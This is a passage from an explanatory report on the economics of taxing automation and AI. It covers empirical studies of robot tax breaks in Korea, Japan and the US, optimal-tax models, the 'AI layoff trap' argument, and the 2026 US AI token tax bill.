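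The fall in investment also looks too large for the credit cut to explain. The average firm in the sample invests 6 percent of its assets a year. Even if all of that went on automation, losing two points of credit would cost the firm 0.12 percent of its assets, yet affected firms cut investment by an average of 2.8 percent of assets. Kang, Lee and Quach found in tax returns that just under a quarter of large firms claimed the credit. If only those firms had reacted, they would have had to cut investment by about 11 percent of their assets on average, nearly twice what the average firm invests. The estimate probably includes the effect of the government's other measures against big companies, or of what firms expected it to do next.

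### Had Korean firms bought too many robots?

After firms with easier access to finance lost part of the credit, their sales rose by about 6 percent and their operating profit by about 19 percent relative to unaffected firms. Holtmann and colleagues conclude that the old credit had led these firms to buy robots that were not worth their full price, and that the cut led them to spend the money better.

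Economic theory supports the idea, since a 5 percent credit makes it profitable to buy a machine that returns only 96 cents on the dollar, but the evidence is weaker. When Braun tests whether the change in investment caused the improvement in profits, the test fails for the relevant firms because their total investment did not change, which leaves no change to link to the profits. A 19 percent gain is also surprisingly large for firms that lost only a small subsidy. Larger and older firms may have had better years than the firms in the comparison group.

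Braun concludes, much as Abbott does, that a technology-neutral tax system distorts less than either a special credit or a special tax for robots. Braun also sees little need for a robot tax at present, but thinks one could become useful for redistribution if automation displaced many workers. The finding from Korea may not apply elsewhere, because Korea had 1,000 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2021, compared with 399 in Japan and 397 in Germany. Firms in a country with few robots are less likely to have run out of good uses for them.

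A commentary in The Korea Times (2025) rejects taxes on robots and AI and calls for a 10 percent investment credit for general firms of every size. This credit would favour equipment over workers more than the old one did.

### Japan made robots cheaper

Japan, by contrast, expanded its tax breaks for machinery. From January 2014 to March 2017, it let firms of all sizes write off the latest productivity-enhancing machinery faster or claim a tax credit of 4 or 5 percent. Until March 2016, they could deduct the full cost at once. Smaller firms already had similar tax breaks, so the main change was for larger ones, whose special first-year deduction went from nothing to 100 percent.

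Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots on Sale*, surveyed manufacturers about every robot they had bought since 2010 and received 1,681 replies. Firms bought more robots when they qualified for the faster write-off. Employment did not fall after a firm's first purchase, and both employment and sales had grown one to three years later. Adachi and colleagues found no sign that the number of production workers dropped. In interviews, managers said they planned new tasks for workers before the robots arrived.

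Employment rose by about 2 percent in South Korea after the government cut its tax credit for automation, though perhaps by chance. In Japan, employment also rose by about 2 percent when a firm went from no special write-off to a full one. Changes in robot use cannot explain both increases unless robots affect jobs differently in the two countries.

The Japanese figure probably reflects more than the effect of robots. Going from no special write-off to a full one made a firm only 2.5 percentage points more likely to buy a robot in a given year. If those few extra purchases caused the whole 2 percent rise in average employment, each must have more than doubled the buyer's workforce. The calculation by Adachi and colleagues implies this, and also that buying a robot multiplies sales by eight. The tax break covered other machinery and software too, and firms that used it to expand their factories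 would have hired people whether or not they bought robots.

Larger Japanese firms lost their tax break in March 2017, just before Korea's cut. That should have lowered robot purchases in Japan after 2017, so the Korean study's comparison with Japan may understate how far Korean installations fell.

### Faster write-offs in the United States

In *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine‐Task Jobs*, Tuzel and Zhang (2021) studied a US federal rule that lets small businesses deduct the cost of equipment immediately, up to a yearly limit. When Congress raised the limit, some states raised it for their own taxes too and others did not. In both groups of states, Tuzel and Zhang compared small firms, which could use the rule, with firms that invested too much to qualify.

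Total employment did not change significantly, but the kinds of jobs did. In their 2018 draft, Tuzel and Zhang estimate that raising a state's limit by $250,000 cut routine jobs, such as those of bank tellers and assembly workers, by 6 percent over three years. Skilled jobs, such as those of managers and engineers, rose by about 3.5 percent. Firms hired the skilled workers almost at once and shed the routine workers later, so a government that checked the results after a year would see only the gain in skilled jobs. Tuzel and Zhang counted positions and could not follow individual workers, but a dismissed bank teller rarely becomes an engineer at the same firm.

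*Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior* (Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, 2019) studied US bonus depreciation, the forerunner of today's full expensing, from 2002 to 2012. Bonus depreciation helps most with equipment that firms would otherwise write off slowly, so counties whose industries used such equipment gained more. Employment was 1.9 percent higher in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th, and the policy cost the government about $53,000 per job. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) also found employment gains from cheaper capital.

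Employment in the more exposed counties grew until 2005 and then levelled off, while the stock of equipment kept growing. Average earnings did not rise. Garrett and colleagues conclude that replacing workers with machines became easier for firms over time, and they advise "extreme caution" to anyone who hopes to create jobs with such policies.

| Policy | Who was compared | Change in employment |
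|---|---|---|
| Korea cuts its automation credit, 2018 | Affected and unaffected firms | +2%, not significant |
| Japan speeds up write-offs, 2014–2017 | Eligible and ineligible firms | +2% |
| US states raise the expensing limit | Small firms, against larger firms and other states | No clear change in total; routine −6%, skilled +3.5% |
| US bonus depreciation, 2002–2012 | More and less exposed counties | +1.9% |

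All these policies changed the price of machines, whereas Norway raised the cost of workers by increasing payroll taxes for some firms. Ku, Schönberg and Schreiner (2026), in *Taxing Labor*, found that firms facing larger increases cut employment sharply, spent more on research and adopted more automation. Output per worker rose, but the share of the firm's income that went to workers fell. The effect on jobs is clear here, as one would expect from a tax on the whole wage.

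### How the findings fit together

Part of the disagreement comes from what the tax breaks covered. Korea's credit was for automation, while bonus depreciation applied to nearly all equipment. The industries that bonus depreciation helped most included restaurants and hotels. A restaurant that buys a second oven needs another cook, so general tax breaks for equipment should be better for employment than breaks for machines that do people's work.

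The rest comes from which firms are compared. Suppose two factories each employ 100 people and make 1,000 parts a day. One buys robots, needs only 70 people for 1,000 parts, cuts its price and sells 1,600. It now employs 112 people. Its rival's sales drop to 600 parts, and it keeps 60 people. A researcher who compares the two will find more jobs at the factory with robots, and its managers will truthfully say that they dismissed nobody, but the industry has lost 28 jobs.

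Evidence from several countries fits this pattern. In the Netherlands, Acemoglu et al. (2025) found that when a firm adopts robots, employment falls at competing firms, although wages there rise. Baur, Flach and Gourevich (2022) describe Spanish research in which firms with robots grew while those without them shrank, and American research in which robots reduced employment and wages in local labour markets.

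An economy can still avoid an overall loss, because customers who pay less for parts spend the savings elsewhere. In Germany, new service jobs largely made up for the factory jobs that robots displaced between 1994 and 2014, according to research cited in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages*. However, Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2021) found in *Automation and Taxation* that the spread of robots in 19 EU countries before 2008 reduced both tax revenue and the income of labour and capital.

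The Korean firms affected by the cut could hire more people without increasing the total number of jobs in Korea. If they lost sales to foreign factories or to rivals that kept the full credit, the country could lose jobs. Holtmann and colleagues compare firms with each other, so they cannot measure these national effects. The same limit applies to the evidence from Japan, where eligible firms may have taken business from others.

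### From factory robots to AI software

One lesson for AI from the studies of robots is that firms respond to the price of a machine, and respond most when the machine saves them little. In the earlier example, the clerk costs $4.00 a question and the program costs 40 cents. A tax change of Korean size, about 2 percent of the price, would add less than a cent to the program's cost. It would stop the shop from buying a program only if that program cost more than about $3.92 a question. If most AI tools save a great deal, such a change would barely slow their adoption, whatever its effect on robots.

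Korea's credit would also miss AI that firms rent by the month, since, like US expensing, it applies only to what a firm buys.

The workers at risk also differ. Robots mostly affected less skilled men in factories, but Aum and Shin (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Digital Technologies*, found that newer digital technologies reduced employment mainly among highly skilled workers and women, especially in services outside information technology. Tuzel and Zhang's results may be a better guide than the robot studies, since they include bank tellers and travel agents, but the reassuring growth in skilled jobs that they found may not happen with AI.

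Direct evidence on AI in Korean firms is more positive than that from the robot studies. Park and Shin (2025), in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity*, found that firms adopting AI increased employment and output per worker, though the first new jobs were temporary and labour's share of income fell. A Bank of Korea study, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*, also found more jobs at firms with AI. The two studies disagree about robots, which raised employment in Park and Shin's data and lowered it by about 2 percent in the Bank of Korea's. Like the robot studies, the AI findings do not establish what happened at the adopting firms' competitors.

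Speed may matter most. Tuzel and Zhang found a delay of up to two years before firms cut routine jobs, which they suggest is because new equipment takes time to install and bring into full production. A firm can give a program to every clerk much faster than it can rebuild an assembly line, so the delay may be shorter with AI, leaving workers and governments less time to adjust.

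## Economic models of when to tax automation

If AI spreads faster than workers can change jobs, a government could tax automation to slow it down. Most economists start out sceptical of such a tax. Under the standard theory, a government should leave firms free to choose between people and machines and raise its revenue elsewhere. This is the strongest economic argument for neutrality. Economists who favour taxing robots or AI have built models that drop different assumptions of the theory, and the size and timing of the tax depend on which assumption they drop.

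### Why the standard theory leaves machines untaxed

Suppose an economy has one factory and one call centre, and both use workers and machines. The factory's owner has bought machines up to the point where one more would replace two workers. The call centre's owner pays a tax on machines and has stopped earlier, where one more would replace three workers. If one machine moves from the factory to the call centre, the factory needs two more workers and the call centre needs three fewer to produce as much as before. That frees one person to do something else, so the tax was wasting that person's work.

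A tax on machines in both places would also be wasteful, because it takes work to make a machine. If building and running a machine takes two people's work and the machine does the work of three, a tax that stops a firm from buying it wastes one person's work.

In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that a government should avoid this kind of waste even if it needs a lot of money and wants to help the poor. It can instead tax what people earn and buy, since neither tax makes two firms pay different prices for the same machine. Once the government has set those taxes well, a tax on machines only leaves less to share out.

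The proof is a good argument against a special tax on robots, but it does not support Abbott's idea that a worker and a machine should cost the employer the same after tax. A government may tax wages and leave machines untaxed, as long as every firm pays the same price for the same kind of work. The wage tax also applies to machines indirectly, since the firms that build them pay it on their engineers' wages.

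Diamond and Mirrlees assume that the government can set a separate tax rate for each kind of work. With that power, it would let a shop replace its clerks with a better program and then cut taxes on clerks alone. Real tax codes base taxes mainly on income, so a clerk and a florist who each earn $40,000 pay about the same. The proof also assumes that markets work well, so it leaves out displaced workers who cannot borrow or who need years to find a new job.

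### Taxing robots to narrow the wage gap

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2020), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, study a government that cannot tax each occupation separately. In their model, robots replace people in routine jobs and make people in other jobs more productive. As robots get cheaper, the wage gap between the two groups widens, and under the current US tax system inequality could rise greatly. The government could tax high earners more, but they would then work less. A tax on robots narrows the wage gap before income tax applies.

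Suppose the government wants to move $1,000 from a manager to a clerk, and doing it through income tax would cost the economy $300 in lost work. A small robot tax might do it for much less, because it deters only the robot purchases that would have saved firms almost nothing. As the robot tax rises, it deters purchases that would have saved firms more, so at some point income tax becomes the cheaper way to move another dollar.

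In this model, the best robot tax is temporary because today's routine workers are too far into their careers to change occupation, while young people choose theirs knowing that robots are coming. Once the current routine workers have retired, the best tax is zero. That could take a long time, since a clerk who is 25 now may work for another 40 years.

A robot tax is also far from the best way to reduce inequality. Rebelo, Guerreiro and Teles (2022), in a summary of the same work, find that taxing robots and making today's income tax more progressive would reduce inequality, but with a substantial loss of efficiency. An income tax redesigned from scratch would do so with a smaller loss. They also find that if everyone receives an equal cash payment, taxing robots is worthwhile as long as people still do some of the routine work. After that, there are no routine wages left for the tax to support.

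Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning of MIT reach a similar conclusion while assuming less about the technology. They express the best robot tax in terms of quantities economists can measure, above all how robots change wages at different income levels. Concern about inequality justifies some tax, but the tax may need to fall as robots spread, even while inequality grows, because each extra dollar spent on robots can move wages less as firms buy more of them. They also find that better technology remains as valuable as it would be in an economy with perfect taxes, so their argument is no reason to discourage inventors.

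*Optimal Taxation of Robots*, by Uwe Thuemmel, also uses a robot tax to reduce wage inequality. According to *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026), Thuemmel would subsidise robots while they are new and tax them once they become cheaper and inequality widens. Guerreiro and colleagues, by contrast, would start with a tax and end with none.

All these models describe robots that replace routine workers and help professionals. AI can do professionals' work, and so far it seems to narrow the gap between office workers and manual workers, according to *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026). While that continues, there is little reason to tax AI to reduce inequality. In the paper's model, a tax becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, which could happen soon given the pace of progress. The argument for a robot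 tax therefore does not automatically apply to AI, and a government that taxed AI too early for this reason could protect people who were already better off than most.

### Taxing automation to give workers time

Other models concern the speed of automation. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, assume that workers need time to move to new jobs. Losses do less harm when they are gradual. The company in the earlier example automated half its clerks' work over five years and had to dismiss nobody. A temporary tax on the new technology spreads out the losses, and the government phases out the tax as workers move.

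Lehr and Restrepo allow for workers putting less effort into changing jobs when policy shields them. They also count existing income taxes and benefits, which soften the loss of a job and so reduce the need for the tax. In the 2022 version, they apply their formulas to the automation of routine jobs, Chinese imports, and Colombia's opening to foreign trade in 1990. They conclude that Colombia should have opened more gradually.

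Beraja and Zorzi, in *Inefficient Automation*, add that displaced workers often cannot borrow. Suppose automation costs a clerk $10,000 in pay this year and raises the incomes of people like the clerk by $12,000 next year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that is a good deal, but a clerk who cannot borrow and is behind on the rent would turn it down. Firms use their investors' interest rate to weigh future gains against present losses, so they automate sooner than the people who bear the early losses would choose.

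Beraja and Zorzi recommend slowing automation even if the government does not care about inequality. They estimate that doing so raises welfare by 4 percent, and much of that gain remains when the government already provides generous social insurance. An early version of their paper estimated that the best speed of automation is about half the market speed. Taxing automation is still a second choice, because the government in their model cannot get enough money directly to displaced workers. If it could lend to them cheaply until they found work, it would have less reason to slow automation.

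### A temporary tax in numbers

Suppose a company's 100 clerks answer a million questions a year at $4.00 per question. One program can answer half the questions for 40 cents each, and another can answer a further fifth for $3.80 each. The government taxes the price of AI programs at 10 percent in the first year, 6 percent in the second and 3 percent in the third, and then ends the tax.

| Year | Tax | $3.80 program, with tax | 40-cent program, with tax | Clerks employed |
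|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $4.18 | $0.44 | 50 |
| 2 | 6% | $4.03 | $0.42 | 50 |
| 3 | 3% | $3.91 | $0.41 | 30 |
| 4 | none | $3.80 | $0.40 | 30 |

The company buys the 40-cent program immediately, because waiting a year would save it less than two cents a question in tax and cost it more than $3.50 a question. Buying the $3.80 program does not save the company money until the third year, so 20 clerks keep their jobs for two more years. Having clerks answer 200,000 questions a year costs 20 cents more per question than using the program, or $80,000 over the two years. That is $4,000 per clerk, about five weeks' pay. The delay is worth its cost if two years' warning spares each clerk more than five weeks without work.

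A percentage tax suits this purpose because it falls hardest on the programs that save the least. If it covers all AI programs, officials do not have to determine which ones replace people, a task Katz thought impossible, but the tax would then also delay some tools that help clerks with harder questions.

The tax does not help the 50 clerks whom the 40-cent program replaces. Delaying that program by a year would cost $1.8 million, or $36,000 per clerk, while giving each clerk half a year's pay would cost $1 million in total. A temporary tax therefore suits so-so automation, and cash payments to workers suit automation that saves a great deal. But the tax in the example raises only about $61,000 in three years, so the payments would need another source of funding.

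A tax like this has to start before most firms have automated. There may still be time, since only 37 percent of US firms with at least 250 employees used AI in any business function in May 2026, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*. In that article, the economist Raghuram Rajan proposes the opposite schedule, in which a tax on AI use starts low, to avoid slowing adoption, and rises with experience.

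Rajan mainly aims to offset the payroll tax, a lasting problem that needs a lasting tax. A rising tax is poorly suited to slowing a transition, because firms that buy machines outright have a reason to buy them before the tax goes up. This risk is smaller when firms rent AI by the month, because they cannot stock up in advance.

### The AI layoff trap

The models so far are about harm to workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that automation can also hurt the firms that automate, because the workers they displace are customers too. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but its competitors share the loss of that worker's spending.

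Suppose a town has seven shops, and each employs 100 clerks on $40,000 a year. A program can do a clerk's work for $12,000 a year, which saves the shop $28,000. Fitting the program into the business costs $400 a year for the first clerk's tasks, $800 for the second's, and so on, because it gets harder as the program takes over more of the work. A clerk who loses a job recovers 30 percent of the lost income from new work or benefits, and so is $28,000 a year poorer. Clerks spend half their income in the seven shops, so each lost job costs the shops $14,000 a year in sales, or $2,000 per shop. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these proportions to illustrate their model.

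A shop counts only its own $2,000. It replaces clerks as long as the extra set-up cost is below $26,000, which means 65 clerks. If the seven shops decided together, they would count the whole $14,000 and stop at 35. In general:

clerks replaced when firms compete = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

clerks replaced when firms decide together = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

Here s is the saving per job, ℓ is the sales lost per job, N is the number of firms, and k is the rise in set-up cost with each further job ($400 in the example).

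| Clerks replaced at each shop | Change in each shop's yearly profit | Average income of all the clerks, employed or not |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $40,000 |
| 35 | +$238,000 | $30,200 |
| 65 | +$52,000 | $21,800 |

Every shop would be better off if all of them stopped at 35. But a shop that goes on to 65 while the others stop at 35 earns another $174,000 and costs each of its six rivals $60,000. It gains the same $174,000 whatever the others do, so every shop goes on to 65, even if all the owners foresee the result. For the same reason, a promise to stop at 35 would not last.

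More competition makes this worse because each shop bears a smaller part of the loss. With two shops, each would replace 52 clerks, while a single shop would replace only 35. Better AI can also widen the gap. If a program serves more customers than a clerk can, each shop hopes to take business from its rivals by replacing more clerks, but the gains cancel out when they all do it.

### Why they favour a tax

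Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a Pigouvian tax, which is a charge equal to the harm an action does to others. The tax is ℓ × (1 − 1 ÷ N), the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals. In the example, it is $12,000 for each job a shop automates, and each shop would then choose to stop at 35. The tax would double the price of the program. It is also about twice the payroll tax on a $40,000 wage, counting both halves, so it is far from neutral.

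The other policies in the paper do less to change the decision. If the government takes 21 percent of a shop's profit, the choice that earns most before tax still earns most after it. A universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, brings money into the shops whether or not they dismiss anyone. Requiring shops to share profits with workers helps a little, because some of the money comes back as sales. But even if the workers received all the profits, each shop would replace 61 clerks instead of 65.

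Retraining addresses the cause of the harm by helping displaced clerks recover more of their income. If they recovered 65 percent instead of 30, the shops would replace slightly more clerks, 67, but the number that is best for the shops as a group would rise to 52. The harm would shrink despite the extra automation because each lost job would do less damage. If new jobs paid better than the old ones, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation.

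Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that the tax has practical problems. A tax authority would have to know how much each firm has automated, though it could use payroll and purchasing records. A country that acted alone might push automation abroad, so they suggest border charges like those for carbon. They still conclude that only such a tax can remove the excess automation completely, but they don't weigh each policy's other costs and benefits.

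### What the result depends on

In the model, the town's shops keep selling the same quantity of goods, and prices fall until customers buy all of it. The $14,000 in lost sales revenue therefore comes from lower prices, and customers gain what the shops lose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave out that gain because they compare only profits and clerks' incomes. They accept a related point, that their money measure understates how much more people can buy when AI is more productive.

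The answer changes when customers are included, and it also depends on the share of income that displaced clerks recover. Acemoglu and colleagues put the lasting loss from losing a job at 5 to 25 percent of earnings, so a recovery share of 85 percent is a reasonable alternative to 30 percent, at least for clerks who find work again.

| Clerks replaced at each shop | Clerks recover 30% | Clerks recover 85% |
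|---|---|---|
| What competing shops choose | 65 | 68 |
| Best for the shops together | 35 | 62 |
| Best for shops and customers | 70 | 70 |
| Best for shops, customers and clerks | 0 | 55 |

Once customers are counted, the shops no longer automate too much for businesses and shoppers combined. The case for slowing down then comes from the clerks' lost income, as in the models of Guerreiro and colleagues or Lehr and Restrepo. The strength of that case depends on how much income the clerks recover. No automation is worthwhile if they recover 30 percent, because each clerk then loses as much as the program saves, but most of it is worthwhile if they recover 85 percent.

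Falling prices are also the main objection in economist Brian Albrecht's *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to an essay that predicted an endless spiral of AI layoffs. Albrecht writes that there is a natural brake: "It's called prices." He adds that AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which is also demand. In the seven-shop town, the money spent on the program leaves and never returns, but in a whole economy somebody receives it and spends or invests at least part of it.

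Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas have partial replies. Lower wages would make automation less attractive, but each firm would still ignore its rivals' losses. If owners spent half their profits in the shops, each shop would still replace 61 clerks. They also think that modeling a single sector understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. That is true, but the savings from automation also reach other industries, and the model leaves out most of those savings. The argument for a trap is more convincing for a region that buys its AI from elsewhere than for a country that builds it.

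The argument would also be more convincing if prices were slow to fall, because shops would then sell less and dismiss still more people, as in the slumps John Maynard Keynes described. John Ganz, in Unpopular Front, reads the paper as describing this kind of slump, and also as a version of Marx's idea that competition forces firms into self-defeating investments. Ganz thinks a tax is too mild a remedy and wants society to coordinate investment decisions. The more familiar remedy for an ordinary shortage of spending is for central banks to cut interest rates.

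In Forward Future, basic income campaigner Scott Santens accepts the trap but disputes Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's finding that a basic income does not affect a firm's decision. That finding follows from their definition of basic income as a fixed sum that cannot affect the decision. Santens argues that a guaranteed income would help people retrain or hold out for a better job, which would raise the share of income they recover. That is possible, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say their result does not apply to every design. Santens cites Alaska's yearly payment to residents, which did not reduce employment overall. This suggests that such payments do little to reduce employment, but it does not show that they help displaced people find better jobs.

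Santens would tax automation to pay for a dividend, not to slow automation down. Those two aims conflict, because a tax that stops automation raises no revenue from it. *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All* (2026) would let firms avoid the tax by sharing their gains, for example through lower prices or a four-day week at full pay.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas make the testable prediction that if the trap is real, profits should fall while layoffs spread, especially in industries with many small competitors. They say that displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale, and describe their result as a vulnerability rather than a present crisis.

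### If wages stop being the main tax base

Slowing automation and replacing lost revenue are separate problems. Taxes on labour supply two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia, ask what governments should tax if that source dries up. *Position* (2026), a paper on token taxes, gives their formula for the most that taxes on labour can raise:

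highest labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5 and the labour share is 60 percent, labour taxes could raise at most 46 percent of GDP. With the same ε and a labour share of 30 percent, they could raise at most 26 percent, about what all levels of US government collect today, but only with an 87 percent tax on wages. At a labour share of 10 percent, the limit is under 10 percent of GDP. These lower limits would apply only if the labour share fell sharply, which ITIF considers highly unlikely.

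Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divide the economic change brought by AI into two stages. In the first, AI displaces human labour but people still consume most of what the economy produces. For this stage, Korinek and Lockwood propose relying mainly on consumption taxes, which reach people who live on profits as well as those who live on wages. Under a value added tax, the common form of consumption tax outside the US, a company reclaims the tax on a program it buys, so the tax does not affect its choice between buying the program and employing a clerk.

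Korinek and Lockwood also expect taxing goods at different rates to become more useful. Today a higher rate on luxuries discourages people from earning the money to buy them, much as a higher income tax would. If incomes depended less on work, this discouragement would matter less.

Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026) distinguishes final services from productive capital. An AI tutor that a family pays for is a final service, and taxing it is like taxing any other purchase. An AI system that a shop uses to answer refund questions is an input, so taxing it would distort production in the way Diamond and Mirrlees warned about. A tax on all AI use would fall on both. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore replace lost wage taxes with taxes on household spending, an approach that stays close to neutrality because firms would choose freely between people and machines.

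In the second stage, which is far more speculative, AI systems that act on their own produce most of the economy's value and use up a growing share of it, for instance to build more computers. Taxing human consumption would then miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting a natural resource. Overfishing this year leaves fewer fish to breed, and taxing AI systems heavily now leaves them less to grow with. The best rate depends on how much people value income today over income later, so an impatient society would tax more at first and have a smaller AI economy to tax afterwards.

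## The 2026 bill to tax AI tokens

Korinek and Lockwood would leave the AI that businesses use untaxed and tax household spending instead. A US House bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044), would do the opposite and tax companies that sell AI. It would raise the rate when unemployment rises and spend the money on public jobs. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the bill on August 6, 2026.

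In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) makes an argument close to Abbott's. A company that automates a job stops paying payroll tax on it, which Casar calls "functionally a tax break", and a tax on AI would start to offset that advantage. Casar also wants the tax to slow layoffs and pay for new jobs. A rate that suits one of these aims may not suit the others.

### Who would pay

AI models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers usually charge business customers by the token. The bill would tax companies that develop large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, or sell access to them. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a bill tracker's summary, a company would owe either 2 percent of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3 percent of what it charges for AI services, including certain dealings with related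 companies, whichever is larger. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt.

The "token tax" would mainly be a 3 percent tax on AI sales, because the 3 percent calculation would determine the tax on most of them. If a customer pays $100 for tokens worth $100, the company owes $2 under the token method and $3 under the 3 percent method. The token method gives the larger figure only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times what the company charges, as when it gives a chatbot away or sells heavy users a cheap subscription.

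In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* post, Casar said that using two measures stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. His article in May had suggested measuring the number of tokens and the computing power instead.

Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, so there may be nobody selling access to tax. For these models, the bill would tax the company that deploys the model, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

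The 2 and 3 percent rates apply while U-4 unemployment is at or below 5 percent. U-4 counts people who are looking for work and people who have stopped looking because they think there are no jobs for them. Formulas in the bill raise both rates when U-4 is above 5 percent. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

The bill has made little progress. U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) was referred to the Committee on Education and Workforce and to Ways and Means, the committee that writes tax law. PRIA lists three cosponsors, all Democrats, and no roll-call votes. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and if the bill has not become law by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

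### What the money would buy

All the tax revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The agency's name recalls the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans in the 1930s. States, local governments, tribes, schools and nonprofits would compete for grants to hire people in 17 areas, including child care, housing, health and local news. The jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health coverage comparable to that of federal employees, and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A person would have to do each job's main duties, so grants could not pay for jobs that consist of monitoring software.

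Up to a fifth of the fund could go to training each year. In the interview, Casar called a small universal basic income "dystopic" and compared relying on training alone to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic".

The starting rates would fund few jobs. If a job with these benefits costs $60,000 a year, every $100 billion of taxable AI sales would pay for 50,000 jobs. One percentage point of US unemployment is about 1.7 million people, and hiring them all would cost $102 billion a year. If AI sales were $500 billion, the tax rate would have to be about 20 percent to cover that. Casar accepts that the rate may need to change, and points to a fee on US telephone companies that changes every quarter to cover the cost of subsidised phones.

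Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says the tax will raise little if predictions of mass replacement prove wrong. The rate would stay low in that case, but the tax could still raise a lot, because revenue would grow with AI sales, including sales of AI that helped workers and led to no dismissals.

### The clerk's tax and the program's tax

Suppose, as before, that a clerk earns $40,000 a year and answers 10,000 questions, at $4 each. The employer pays $3,060 in payroll tax. A program that costs 40 cents a question does the same work for $4,000, and the bill would add $120 if the provider passed on the whole tax. The payroll tax is about 25 times as large. The tax on the program would have to be 76.5 percent to equal it in dollars.

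Taxing the program the same number of dollars as the clerk would not be neutral, though, because the program uses far fewer resources. A neutral tax would let the shop choose whichever is cheaper before tax. Payroll tax raises the clerk's cost from $4.00 to about $4.31 a question, so the shop now has a reason to buy any program that costs less than $4.31, even if it costs more than the clerk's wage. Under the bill, that limit would fall to about $4.18. A tax of 7.65 percent, the employer's payroll tax rate, would lower it to $4.00. The bill would therefore remove about two-fifths of the bias towards machines.

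That assumes the employer bears its share of the payroll tax. Michel argues that workers bear it through lower pay. If employers bear less than about two-fifths of it, the bill favours the clerk even at 3 percent. It would also favour the clerk if high unemployment pushed the token tax rate above 7.65 percent. At the starting rate, the bill probably falls short of neutrality for clerks on or near the minimum wage, whose pay employers cannot easily cut.

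Critics say the tax would slow adoption, which Casar calls "a feature as much as a bug", but the starting rate of 3 percent would also do little to slow automation. It would stop the shop from buying programs that cost between $4.18 and $4.31 a question. The 40-cent program would still save the shop about $39,000 a year for each clerk it replaced.

### Would the higher rates apply now?

U-4 is usually two or three tenths of a point above the headline unemployment rate, so the bill's threshold is equivalent to a headline rate of about 4.7 or 4.8 percent. The headline rate was 4.4 percent at the end of 2025, so the bill's starting tax rates would have applied. A mild recession could push unemployment above the threshold and raise the tax on AI even if AI had not caused the job losses.

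The opposite mistake is also possible, because AI can do a lot of damage in one occupation without moving the national rate. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison allows for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a general slump in the technology industry is a less likely explanation, but other causes remain possible.

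The Yale Budget Lab, also in 2025, found no clear disruption in the mix of occupations across the economy. The two findings are compatible because young people in the jobs most exposed to AI are a small part of the workforce. Both predate the much more capable models of 2026.

Gartner's survey implied that firms had cut about 3.5 percent of their customer service agents because of AI. The US has nearly three million customer service workers, so the same percentage cut nationwide would remove about 100,000 jobs. Even if none of the people who lost them found other work, U-4 would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

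U-4 also misses clerks who move to worse-paid jobs or work fewer hours, since they still count as employed. The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to study such effects of AI, but the bureau's findings would not affect the tax rate.

Choi and Connell, whose paper TaxProf Blog (2026) summarises, propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when they rise. In their model, a fixed AI tax works well if AI mostly replaces workers but causes large losses if AI mostly helps them, and a fixed subsidy has the opposite problem. Of the policies they compare, only the wage-based one improves welfare in both cases. The bill adopts only part of this idea, since its rate can rise but never fall below the starting level. Real wages are also an imperfect signal, because inflation can lower them even when AI has had no effect on them.

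A trigger can also work without a tax on AI. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October 2026 that would double the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped. The bill would help people who lost their jobs for any reason, whether or not AI was the cause.

### Gates's taxes and reserved jobs

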